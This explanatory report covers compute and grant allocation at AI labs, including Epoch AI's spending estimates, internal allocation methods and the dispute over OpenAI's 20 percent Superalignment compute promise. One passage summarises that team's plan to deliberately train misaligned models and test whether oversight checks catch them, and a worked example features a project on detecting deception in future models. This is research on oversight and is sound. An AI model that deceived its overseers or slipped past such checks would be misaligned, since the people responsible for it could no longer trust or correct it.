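# Transparency of compute and grant allocation in AI labs and research funding

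## What do AI labs and funders allocate, and what could they disclose?

Companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, divide computing power, staff and money among competing uses. Some of these resources go to capability research, which aims to make AI systems do more, or do it better or more cheaply. Others go to safety research, which aims to reduce the harm those systems may cause, for instance by testing a model for dangerous abilities before release. Foundations, government bodies and private donors also fund safety research and choose which projects to support. Most of these decisions are discretionary, meaning that a few people make them by judgement, with no binding published rule, and outsiders learn only some of the amounts, criteria and reasons.

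Companies cite their safety work when they ask for public trust, but nobody can assess that claim without knowing how many resources they devote to that work. Researchers also worry that when a few funders support most of a field, those funders' preferences can determine which questions anyone studies.

### Compute, staff, grants, credits and access

Compute is the processing capacity of AI chips. People measure it in chip-hours or, for a mix of chips, in equivalents of Nvidia's H100. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, converts other chips to H100 equivalents by comparing their rated 8-bit operations per second with the H100's 1,979 trillion.

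Compute is scarce even for rich companies. Anthropic described this unusually directly in its S-1, the registration statement a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. The filing became public on 26 October 2026, and by 17 November Anthropic had reached *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and that customers want more of it than the company has. Chip time used for a safety experiment therefore can't go to paying customers or the next model.

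Research staff are the other large internal resource, since a team can do little with chips if it has no engineers to run the experiments. Outsiders mostly receive grants, which provide money for a stated project or period. AI companies can also give them API credits. An API lets a researcher's program send requests to a company's model, normally for a fee, and credits waive that fee up to a limit. Model access covers things that customers cannot ordinarily buy, such as use of an unreleased model, a version without the usual refusals, or a view of the model's internal workings.

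Credits and model access are hard to list as dollar amounts. Tom's Hardware estimated that Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs in the first half of 2026. At that margin, a $10,000 credit might cost the company about $1,500 in computing, if the researcher's use resembles the average customer's. The real cost is higher when chips are scarce, because the company also gives up a sale. Access to an unreleased model has no list price.

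### Where a company's compute goes

A frontier company, one whose models are among the most capable in existence, uses chips in several ways. Customer inference runs a finished model to answer users. Internal inference runs one for the company's own staff and software agents, to write code, grade another model's answers and produce synthetic data for later training. Experiments are runs at various scales that show which ideas work, and some of them produce whole models that the company never releases. The final training run produces the model that the company sells. Idle capacity consists of chips that the company pays for but leaves unused between runs, after a failed job or in reserve for peak demand.

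Safety work is spread across the categories in this division rather than having its own. For example, a study of a model's inner workings is an experiment, and a filter that screens customers' requests runs alongside customer inference.

AI companies rarely publish how they split compute between R&D and serving customers (inference). Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's 2024 compute spending was about $5 billion for R&D, which includes experiments, training and other research, and $1.8 billion for inference. These figures draw on press reports of documents given to investors in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection. The R&D figure also depends on a guess about amortisation. The press reported $1 billion of research compute amortised over "multiple years", which means it was one year's share of a larger bill. Epoch assumed two years and counted $2 billion; if it had assumed three,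 its R&D estimate would be about $6 billion.

Final training runs took up surprisingly little of this. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put them at 9.6 percent of OpenAI's R&D compute spending, 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers. To price a training run at the Chinese companies they used this formula:

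cost = total operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's theoretical speed that a training run achieves. Denain and Wu assumed utilisation of 0.15 to 0.35 for the main phase of training and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. Across those ranges, the estimated cost of the same run varies by a factor of 4.7. One uncertain model can also change a company's result considerably. Without the Hailuo video models, the share of MiniMax's R&D spending that went to final runs falls to about 12 percent. Final runs appear to be a minority of R&D spending at all three companies, but the exact percentages look unreliable.

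By 2025, OpenAI had shifted compute toward serving customers. Epoch AI reports in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that the company split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference that year.

Internal inference is harder to see, since Anthropic's accounts combine it with training and research. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* separates it, but is a projection, not evidence of current practice. It projects that the leading company will spend 5 to 10 percent of its compute on running AI systems that do research, 35 percent on those systems' experiments and 20 percent on synthetic data. Producing synthetic data also means running models, so internal inference in the broad sense would take 25 to 30 percent of compute. The estimates do not show idle capacity separately, because Epoch AI counts chips as "used" if they are available to the developer and does not model how busy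 they are.

### What three companies spend

Epoch AI has broken down total expenses for the three companies with enough data.

| $ million (share of expenses) | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, Jan–Sep 2025 | Z.ai, Jan–Jun 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | 4,100 (42%) | 142 (45%) | 183 (59%) |
| Inference compute | 2,700 (28%) | 38 (12%) | 9 (3%) |
| Staff | 2,900 (30%), with other costs | 48 (15%) | 72 (23%) |
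| Other | included above | 86 (27%) | 48 (15%) |
| Total expenses | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |

R&D compute is the largest single item in each case, but the columns are not equally reliable. The Anthropic column rests on press reports of the company's "optimistic" projections from December 2025. Epoch derived part of it from a reported gross margin of 40 percent on $4.5 billion of revenue, assuming that the remaining $2.7 billion was the cost of inference. Epoch calls the result "somewhat speculative". According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, the S-1 later put 2025 revenue at $4.6 billion, which supports at least the revenue figure Epoch started from.

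MiniMax and Z.ai had to publish detailed accounts when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, so their columns are more reliable, though still imperfect. Z.ai's R&D compute figure covers fees to outside suppliers but excludes its own hardware. For MiniMax, Epoch's table gives $142 million over nine months, while Denain and Wu give $141 million for the twelve months that include those nine. The longer period cannot have cost less, so one of the figures or dates must be slightly wrong.

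Anthropic's S-1 gives the company's own accounts for 2026, whereas earlier figures came from leaks. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year. Serving customers took $2.38 billion, and Tom's Hardware calculates that at least $5.93 billion, or 66 percent, went to training, research and internal use. Spending is growing so fast that any percentage needs a date. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts spending in the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $10 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

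### How much compute each developer has

A company with cheaper chips can get more computing capacity for each dollar it spends. Epoch AI therefore also estimates capacity at the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents.

| Developer | Median | 90% interval | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | OpenAI's disclosure of its electrical power |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's chip stock and an estimated internal share |
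| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | A leaked OpenAI memo |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's chip stock and an estimated internal share |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceX's statements and satellite images |

All of these are estimates, and only the one for OpenAI starts from the developer's own figure for its total capacity over time. OpenAI said it had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated the number of chips from this figure by assuming that OpenAI bought each type in the same proportion as Nvidia sold it, and dividing by the power each type of server draws. A second calculation, from reported cloud spending, gave a similar result of 1.64 million.

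Epoch's estimate for Anthropic depends on a memo that OpenAI, a rival, sent to its investors. The memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's, yet Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42 percent of OpenAI's. Growth late in the year, cheaper chips or an error in the memo could explain the gap, so Epoch widened its interval.

DeepMind's compute is hard to estimate because it has to be separated from the rest of Google's. Epoch estimates that Google had about 3.42 million H100 equivalents in operation, and Google's finance chief has said that around half of the company's machine-learning compute serves the cloud business. Epoch assumes that DeepMind accounts for 35 percent of the cloud half, where business customers use its Gemini models, and 57 percent of the rest, which makes 46 percent overall, or 1.58 million H100 equivalents. Epoch admits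 to "significant guesswork" in the two DeepMind percentages, so readers cannot tell from the table whether OpenAI or DeepMind had more compute. It uses much the same method for Meta, which divides its chips between its AI lab and its recommendation systems.

### Amounts, criteria and decisions

AI labs and funders could disclose the amounts they gave each recipient, the criteria they applied, and the decisions they made in particular cases. Criteria include scoring schemes and lists of eligible subjects. Information about decisions includes the reasons for a choice, the requests they turned down, and any conflict of interest, such as an official approving a grant to a former employer.

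Suppose a foundation spends $10 million in a year and publishes all 25 of its grants, with names and amounts. Eighteen went to research on the inner workings of AI models, seven to tests for dangerous abilities, and none to the study of how governments should regulate AI. A reader still cannot tell whether the foundation told its reviewers to avoid regulation, whether nobody applied with such a project, or whether one programme officer considers the subject too vague and rejected a dozen good proposals. Published criteria would reveal the instruction, but the reader would need the record of rejections to distinguish between the other two explanations.

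Anthropic's S-1 resembles that foundation's list but has more gaps. It contains large amounts, but Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* also notes that Anthropic withheld its total spending commitments from the 26 October version. Journalists' own totals, compiled on different bases, ranged from $518 billion to $807 billion.

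Companies have a commercial reason to keep detailed compute allocations private. If most R&D compute goes to finding what works, as Denain and Wu's estimates suggest, a competitor who learns which experiments succeeded could repeat the result at a fraction of the cost. This is a fair objection to publishing compute by project, but a much weaker one to publishing a yearly total for safety research or describing how teams apply for chips.

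### A share of what?

A safety share is the fraction of a stated total that goes to safety work. The total can be all compute, R&D compute, staff or budget, and a lab can truthfully report different shares depending on which it chooses. For example, if OpenAI had spent $100 million on safety compute in 2024, that would have been 1.5 percent of all its compute spending, 2 percent of its R&D compute spending, or 20 percent of the cost of its final training runs, based on Epoch's figures for that year.

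A team's share of compute depends as much on when the lab's total is measured as on what the total includes. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew about seventeenfold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, so a team that had a tenth of the fleet in 2023 and kept the same amount of compute would have had about 0.6 percent two years later. Outsiders also don't always know the total. A DeepMind team with 50,000 H100 equivalents would have 5 percent of the lab's compute at the low end of Epoch's interval for the total and 2 percent at the high end. Readers cannot compare OpenAI's promise of 20 percent of its compute with Anthropic's figure of 6 percent unless they know what each is a percentage of.

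### Bias and declared priorities

Agenda bias is a systematic preference for some research questions or methods beyond what the merit of the proposals explains. A reviewer who marks down every proposal on regulation, whoever sends it, has this bias. Viewpoint bias is a systematic preference for applicants who share the allocator's opinions, or for conclusions that match those opinions. An example is a reviewer who welcomes work on catastrophic risk from AI only from people who already believe the risk is high. Both biases can also occur inside a company when managers decide whose requests for chips to grant.

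An openly declared priority is different from either. Suppose a funder announces in advance that it will pay only for research on the inner workings of models, and holds every applicant to that rule. The choice may be unwise, but applicants with other projects know to go elsewhere. The declaration covers only the research topic, however, so the funder would still show viewpoint bias if it rejected well-designed studies because the applicants doubted that such research makes AI safer.

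A lopsided list of grants is weak evidence of bias, because a declared priority or a lopsided pool of applicants can produce the same list. A stronger test would compare accepted and rejected proposals of similar quality. This requires access to the rejected proposals and a judgement of quality that does not come from the funder.

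## How do AI companies decide which teams get compute?

Researchers inside an AI company request chips much as outside researchers apply for grants, but their own managers judge the requests, and they compete for chips with paying customers as well as each other. Most of what outsiders know about the process comes from interviews with OpenAI's executives and from researchers who left Google. Anthropic does not disclose how it divides its shared pool of chips. Meta appears not to have explained publicly how teams in its AI lab get chips, and no company appears to have published a written rule for allocating them.

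### From the company's budget to a running job

A company first has to divide its chips between customers and research. Google divides its computing power among Google DeepMind, products such as search, and cloud customers, who rent the company's own chips (TPUs). It makes this division years in advance, according to a CNBC source cited in The Decoder's *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages*, but priorities can shift with little notice. Bloomberg's *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026) reports that Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company Alphabet, wants company leaders to make sure DeepMind can build cutting-edge models. Google has also made large commitments to cloud customers. Its cloud backlog, meaning contracted work not yet recorded as revenue, nearly doubled in one quarter to more than $460 billion.

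OpenAI ranks its applications, according to a Versolexis transcript of Big Technology's podcast interview *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. Asked why the company had shut down video generation and was preparing a "superapp" for business and coding, Brockman said that a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems were at the top of its "stack rank", and that OpenAI would not have enough compute even for those two. His answer compared applications with each other, so it doesn't show how many chips research gets or who decides that.

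Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, helps divide the company's research chips. In *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026), an interview on the Latent Space podcast, he named three main areas: pre-training, which gives a model broad knowledge; reinforcement learning, which teaches it to reason by rewarding good results; and alignment and post-training, which shape its behaviour after pre-training. Chen said the broad plan should stay stable, but each time OpenAI allocates compute, its research leaders have to ask again whether chips and people are assigned to the highest priorities.

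Chen prefers to give "big swaths of compute" to three to five bets in each research organisation. Managers also get flexible pools of compute, which they can use for ideas they believe in or to adjust the shares set from above. The interviewer said that OpenAI goes through about 300 projects every one to two months, and Chen neither confirmed nor corrected the figure. If his three areas are also three organisations, OpenAI has nine to fifteen main bets at a time. One bet may contain many projects, but a project outside all of them depends on a manager's pool. Chen groups alignment with post-training, so a long-term alignment project may have to compete with work needed for the next product to be chosen as a main bet.

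Reviews of the compute budget may happen less often than the project reviews. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI reassesses the budget quarterly. It also reported that the Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, received far less compute from this budget than OpenAI had promised.

A researcher who needs more compute than a manager can give has to persuade people further up. Chen said that OpenAI's leaders like to be convinced that they are wrong, and that ideas nobody at the top had planned have become core parts of the research roadmap. But convincing them usually takes experimental evidence, so a researcher needs some compute before making a case for more, probably from a manager's flexible pool. At Google, the request may need approval from much higher up. Anna Goldie, who left DeepMind to found a startup, told Bloomberg that she no longer has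 to ask "like 10 layers above me for permission". Google had offered her more compute to stay, so the risk of losing a researcher can also affect who gets chips.

Finally, scheduling software assigns approved jobs to particular chips. Such software usually starts high-priority jobs first and can interrupt low-priority ones to make room. Neither OpenAI nor Google appears to have published its priority settings. Even an approved project can lose its chips. In 2024, according to former Google researcher Andrew Dai, a large training run led Google to pause some research projects for about three months, and some people abandoned their work.

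Researchers now also use a lot of compute without launching training runs, by handing work to AI agents. *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at API prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, those rates come to about $150,000 and $1.75 million per person, though OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its prices. Because usage differs so much between colleagues, a list of approved training runs would show only part of who gets the compute.

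### What executives say they look for

Google told Bloomberg that it has a "rigorous, ongoing process" for directing compute to the most important priorities, and that it balances current customers' needs against long-term investment in research. Pichai favours DeepMind's models because Google's other work depends on them. Chen looks for projects that fit OpenAI's roadmap, but leaves room for bets that could change how well OpenAI's models improve with more compute.

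These criteria (product demand, expected research gain and fit with the main programme) are sensible, but no executive has said publicly how much each one counts. Suppose one Google manager rejects a safety proposal because customers need the chips, and another approves it as a long-term investment in research. Both have followed Google's stated criteria, so an outsider who knew the criteria and the outcome could not tell whether either manager had made a mistake.

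Dai said the test is narrower in practice, and that researchers who want more compute often choose short-term questions whose answers might go into the next version of Gemini, because leaders can justify those requests more easily. Some safety work passes this test easily, such as a filter that the next Gemini needs before release. Compute is harder to justify for a method of controlling much more capable systems some years from now, because that work isn't tied to a release.

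Personal judgement also matters. When asked how to recognise a promising researcher, Chen said that good managers develop an intuition, and that part of the check is whether the researcher's intuition matches their own. He was talking about people, not compute, but the same managers control flexible pools of compute. If they trust researchers who think as they do, this could create unintended agenda bias. However, Chen says that OpenAI often picks as managers the people who have done the best research, so their intuition may be better than any rule. He also values researchers whose ideas seem almost too crazy.

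### Researchers who left Google

Dai's own case is the most detailed. In the summer of 2025 he photographed a board game in progress and asked Gemini who was winning. Neither Gemini nor rival models could tell. Dai wanted to build a model that understood images better, but after discussing the idea with colleagues he decided he would never get enough compute for it at Google. He left and founded Elorian, a startup that works on visual reasoning.

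In this account, Google never formally refused him, because he worked out what the answer would be and went elsewhere. Comparing accepted and rejected requests would therefore miss him and any safety researcher who had learned not to ask. To learn what its allocation process discourages, a company would have to survey its researchers about projects they had dropped or never proposed.

Ioannis Antonoglou had ample compute at DeepMind while he worked on AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Later, on Gemini, he felt that the company was giving too little compute to post-training. He and his colleague Misha Laskin believed that reinforcement learning was the next frontier, doubted that Google would pursue it, and left in 2024 to found ReflectionAI. OpenAI also values reinforcement learning, which Chen now lists among its main research areas.

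Tom McGrath's account comes closest to describing safety research. He left Google in 2023 and is now chief scientist at Goodfire, a startup that studies the inner workings of AI models. He said some researchers at the top labs work on language models because that work gets priority, even when they are more interested in something else. According to McGrath, those who join the big training run get compute and promotions, while the rest face "the stick that you won’t have any accelerators", meaning AI chips. He does not say that Google refused him chips for a safety project, so his account is evidence of pressure to join the main programme, not of hostility to safety.

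Google answered these complaints with its general statement about a rigorous process. The critics are not neutral either, since most of them run startups that compete with Google for staff. Researchers who got all the chips they wanted also had less reason to leave and talk to a reporter. Still, the critics' accounts agree, and Pichai himself says Google is short of compute in the near term. It seems safe to conclude that work outside the main programme has trouble getting chips at Google, but it is much harder to say how often good projects lose out.

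Several of the founders say they get compute more easily now. Dai explains that a startup that pays for a year of compute will get it, and "no one’s going to take it away from you". Google Cloud sells chips to outside AI companies on these terms, whereas a team inside Google has only its managers' promise. According to The Decoder, one lab, Mirendil, will use more than $100 million worth of Google's and Nvidia's chips.

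### Why concentrate compute?

Executives have good reasons to put most of their compute into a few projects. A large training run needs many thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. If a company splits its chips evenly between two teams, each team will train a weaker model than one team could have trained with all of them.

David Luan led engineering at OpenAI while it worked toward GPT-3, an early large language model, and later helped to lead Google Brain, one of Google's two main AI labs until it merged with DeepMind in 2023. In Latent Space's *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, he explained that Brain gave its researchers credits to buy chips at a price set by supply and demand. Anyone who wanted to run a giant job had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues not to do their own work. Luan thinks Google would have beaten OpenAI if it had given half of its TPUs to Noam Shazeer, a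 Google researcher who already wanted to build a model with a trillion parameters.

Nobody can test that claim, and Luan was on the winning side. His own account also includes evidence against it. Google researchers developed the Transformer, the design on which the GPT models are built, at a time when, as he puts it, researchers wrote papers with their three best friends. The discovery came from small teams that chose their own questions, although a company that concentrated its compute made the best use of it.

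An experiment can also be too small to teach anything. An idea that improves a tiny model may do nothing for a large one, so a useful test has a minimum size. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and the smallest informative experiment needs 15. If it gives 5 units to each of twenty teams, none of them learns anything, but if it gives 15 to each of six teams, it can run six informative experiments and have 10 units left. A lab could easily waste a sizable safety research budget in the same way, by spreading it over too many projects.

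The drawback of central allocation is that a few people's mistakes affect everyone. Chen recalls that when some OpenAI researchers wanted to work on models that reason before answering, colleagues asked why the company should bother when it already had a method that worked. The idea became a major bet, which led to the model o1, only because leaders such as Jakub Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever believed in it. Central allocation worked well in that case, but long-term safety work also needs powerful people who happen to believe in it.

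### Quota, queue and tokens

The way a company allocates chips can at least partly protect safety work from this dependence. The company could reserve a quota for safety, rank all projects in a single queue, or give researchers internal tokens to spend on chips, as Google Brain did with its credits. These methods can treat the same project very differently. In an invented example, a company has 100 units of compute for the next quarter, and each of its four teams wants to run one project. A team that gets fewer units than it needs learns nothing.

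| Project | Units needed | Benefit (points) | Benefit arrives | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next main model | 60 | 180 | This year | 40 |
| Coding agent | 25 | 50 | This year | 25 |
| Image understanding | 15 | 24 | This year | 23 |
| Detecting deception in future models | 10 | 40 | In three years | 12 |

The projects need 110 units in total, so at least one team must wait.

With a quota of 10 percent, the safety team gets its 10 units whatever anyone thinks of the project. The main model and the coding agent take 85 of the other 90. The remaining 5 are too few for image understanding, so the company gives up 24 points this year in exchange for 40 points later. The quota would waste chips if the safety team had no good use for them that quarter, though the company could lend them out until the team needs them. A quota can also be too small for a safety experiment that needs 30 units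 at once, and managers might respond to a request for more by saying that safety has already had its share.

In a ranked queue, everything depends on how the company values a distant benefit. A simple score is:

score = benefit × dᵗ ÷ units needed

Here t is the number of years until the benefit arrives, and d is the fraction of its value that a benefit keeps for each year of delay. The main model scores 3.0, the coding agent 2.0 and image understanding 1.6. The safety project scores 4.0 and comes first if the company counts future benefits in full (d = 1), but it scores 0.5 and comes last if each year of delay halves their value (d = 0.5). In that case, the other three projects use up all 100 units. The safety project beats image understanding only if d is above about 0.74, so a company that discounts future benefits by more than about 26 percent a year will not fund it. A company in a close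 race with rivals might well discount them that steeply.

The result also depends on whose benefit the company counts. If half of the 40 points would go to the public and the company counts only its own half, d has to be above about 0.93 for the safety project to keep its place, which means a discount below about 7 percent a year. The project can lose its place even if nobody is biased against safety and the ranking is consistent.

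Now suppose that each researcher gets one token, worth one unit. The safety team has 12 tokens and needs 10, so it can run its project without asking anyone. The main model's team has 40 tokens and needs 60. Even if the image and safety teams give up all their spare tokens, the main model's team is still 10 short and has to persuade colleagues to drop a project, which is what Luan complained about. The safety project uses 10 tokens, so the safety team will probably be asked to drop it, but it can refuse.

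Managers can get around that refusal by issuing more tokens. Suppose they give the main team 50 extra tokens and let the price follow demand, as Google Brain did. If all teams spend all their tokens, 150 tokens compete for 100 units, and each unit costs 1.5 tokens. The main team's 90 tokens now buy the 60 units it needs, while the safety team's 12 buy only 8. The safety team could save tokens for another quarter or use the credits of teammates who are on vacation or asleep, as Goldie says some Brain researchers did. Tokens therefore protect a safety team only if it has enough researchers and managers do not issue too many extra tokens.

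Companies mix these methods. Chen's big bets resemble a ranked queue, and his managers' flexible pools work like tokens that only managers can spend. Google still keeps a pool of compute for individual researchers, but Dai says supply is constrained while the company trains large models. Of the three methods, a quota gives a long-term safety project the strongest protection, because the project does not have to outrank a product or outbid a larger team. But the quota lasts only as long as executives honour it, because the team has no contract to enforce.

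## What became of OpenAI's promise of 20 percent of its compute?

OpenAI announced the best-known quota for safety research in July 2023, when it promised a fifth of its compute to the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Within a year OpenAI had broken up the team at the centre of the plan, and people who knew the team's work said it had never received anything close to a fifth. OpenAI said it was keeping its promise. The disagreement is about both how much compute the team got and what OpenAI had promised.

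### The wording of July 2023

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a new team in *Introducing Superalignment*, led by Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend. The methods of the time relied on people to judge a model's answers, and OpenAI expected those methods to fail once models could do work too difficult for people to judge.

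The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human, and then scale up the research with "vast amounts of compute". It first had to find a training method in which AI systems help evaluate other AI systems. It would then check the resulting model for bad behaviour and for warning signs in its internal workings. Finally, it would deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its checks caught them. OpenAI gave itself four years. The plan would probably have needed most of its compute late, once the automated researcher existed.

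OpenAI stated the promise twice in the post. After introducing the team, it said it was dedicating 20 percent of the compute it had "secured to date" to "this effort". Further down, it repeated the figure and the words "to date", set a period of four years, and gave the purpose as aligning superintelligence, its term for AI much smarter than people. It called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute. It said the team's work was in addition to existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT.

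Taken literally, "to date" limits the promise to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, however much it bought later. The South China Morning Post left out "to date" and wrote of 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI "has secured over the next four years". Leike also left it out on Twitter, where he wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

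### The team's ten months

In November 2023 OpenAI's board, including Sutskever, voted to fire Sam Altman as chief executive. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. The team carried on without him and in December published experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one. That month OpenAI launched Superalignment Fast Grants for outside researchers.

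Metz (2024), in *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, reported on 14 May that Sutskever was leaving the company. Leike resigned the same week. On 17 May he wrote on X that OpenAI's "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He added that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute" and that its research had become harder and harder to do. OpenAI told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and would give them other jobs. Palazzolo reported for The Information that the company's research organisation absorbed the team.

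Four days after Leike's posts, Fortune published the most detailed account of what had happened to the compute, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never got close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Between meetings to set quarterly compute budgets, the team could ask for "flex" compute, extra capacity for new projects, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused. Bob McGrew, a vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. One source said the shortage had kept the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas.

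Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage started. Five said it got worse after the attempt to remove Altman, and the sources explained that Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments about compute. Another said the team had been short of compute from the beginning, which would mean that even Sutskever's influence had not been enough to secure the quota.

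All of these people spoke anonymously, saying they feared losing their jobs or their vested equity (shares they had already earned). The fear was reasonable, because OpenAI's exit agreements at the time let it take back the equity of former employees who criticised it. Altman said OpenAI had never done so and was changing the agreements. Still, readers can't tell how many of the sources had seen the allocation figures themselves.

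Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike publicly and said they wanted "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Kahn understood this as a shift away from theoretical work on future models and toward testing the ones OpenAI was developing. Several outside AI safety specialists told The Information that separating the team from other researchers might have been a mistake all along. They may be right, but their argument concerns where in the company safety researchers should work, and OpenAI could have moved the team and still kept its promise of compute.

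### The letter to the senators

On 22 July 2024 five US senators wrote to Altman about OpenAI's safety and employment practices. In the Office of Senator Schatz's *Letter to OpenAI* (2024), they first asked whether the company planned to honour its commitment to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety". They asked OpenAI to describe the steps it was taking to do so or, if it had no such plan, to state the percentage it was actually dedicating.

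When the senators asked OpenAI about its promise, they left out "secured to date", which made the promise larger, and replaced superintelligence alignment with AI safety in general, which made it easier to keep. They asked for a percentage only if OpenAI did not intend to honour the promise, so OpenAI could say it would honour it without giving a figure.

BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied to US lawmakers on 31 July that the company would uphold the promise. OpenAI also wrote in the letter that it had always meant the compute for safety work across the company, not for one team. Altman made the same point in a post that NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers* reproduced.

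| Statement | Share | Of what | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, 5 July 2023 | 20% | Compute "secured to date" | Four years | Superintelligence alignment |
| Letter to senators, 31 July 2024 | At least 20% | Compute OpenAI "had secured" | Several years | AI safety across the company |
| Altman's post, 1 August 2024 | At least 20% | "The computing resources" | None given | Safety efforts across the company |

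OpenAI's point about the team is fair, since the 2023 post did say many teams would contribute. But the post also distinguished the new effort from work on the safety of current models. The 2024 wording would cover a filter that stops ChatGPT from giving dangerous advice, which the original wording probably would not.

### What 20 percent could have meant

According to one of Kahn's sources, OpenAI never told the team how it would calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent in each year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the rest in the fourth.

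The differences are large because OpenAI's fleet of chips was growing quickly. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in the first year, starting in July 2023, and its fleet then tripled every year. The table shows how many units safety research would get each year, with its share of that year's fleet in brackets.

| Year | Whole fleet | 20% of the whole fleet | 20% of the 2023 stock each year | 5% of the 2023 stock each year |
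|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 (20%) | 20 (20%) | 5 (5%) |
| 2 | 300 | 60 (20%) | 20 (6.7%) | 5 (1.7%) |
| 3 | 900 | 180 (20%) | 20 (2.2%) | 5 (0.6%) |
| 4 | 2,700 | 540 (20%) | 20 (0.7%) | 5 (0.2%) |
| Total | 4,000 | 800 (20%) | 80 (2%) | 20 (0.5%) |

Over four years, the most generous version of the promise provides 40 times as much compute as the least generous. OpenAI's actual growth makes the gap wider. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew seventeenfold in two years, or about fourfold a year. At that rate, 20 percent of its 2023 compute would be 0.3 percent of its total by the fourth year.

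The word "secured" is also ambiguous, because it could include chips OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. If its contracts in July 2023 already covered the second year's 300 units, a fifth would be 60 units a year, or 2.2 percent of the fleet in year four.

The original wording fits both readings based on the 2023 stock much better than it fits a fifth of the whole fleet, but it does little to show which of the two was meant. If that stock produces 100 units of compute a year, reserving a fifth of the chips for four years provides 80 units in total, while spreading a fifth of one year's output over four years provides 20.

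Even the smaller amounts were substantial for a team of this size. Epoch AI's estimates imply that OpenAI had roughly 100,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2023. If it had half that many in July, a fifth would have been 10,000, or 400 for each of the 25 people on the team when it ended. A team might need a year or more to design experiments that use so much compute well, which is a fair reason to start small, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI's leaders kept refusing requests for experiments the team was ready to run.

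### The figure of 1 to 2 percent

In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. It drew on memos compiled by OpenAI staff, including Sutskever, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). According to Tech Brew, the magazine reported that the Superalignment team got only about 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's compute, on the company's oldest hardware.

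This is the only published figure for the team's share, and whether it shows a broken promise depends again on the total. The team existed only in the first of the four years. If it received 1 to 2 percent of the 2023 stock, that would be at most a tenth of 20 percent a year, and also well below 5 percent a year. It would, however, match the schedule of 1 or 2 percent for three years with most of the compute in the fourth.

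The New Yorker's figure of 1 to 2 percent could instead refer to the fleet at the time the team ended. If the fleet tripled smoothly over the first year, it would have reached about 250 units by May 2024. One to 2 percent of that is 2.5 to 5 units, and 5 units is 5 percent of the 2023 stock. The New Yorker's figure could therefore be correct even if OpenAI was on course to keep the weakest versions of its promise. Kahn's sources could also be correct, since 5 percent is far below 20 percent.

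If the figure is a share of chips, the team's share of computing capacity was even lower, because its older chips performed fewer operations per second than newer ones.

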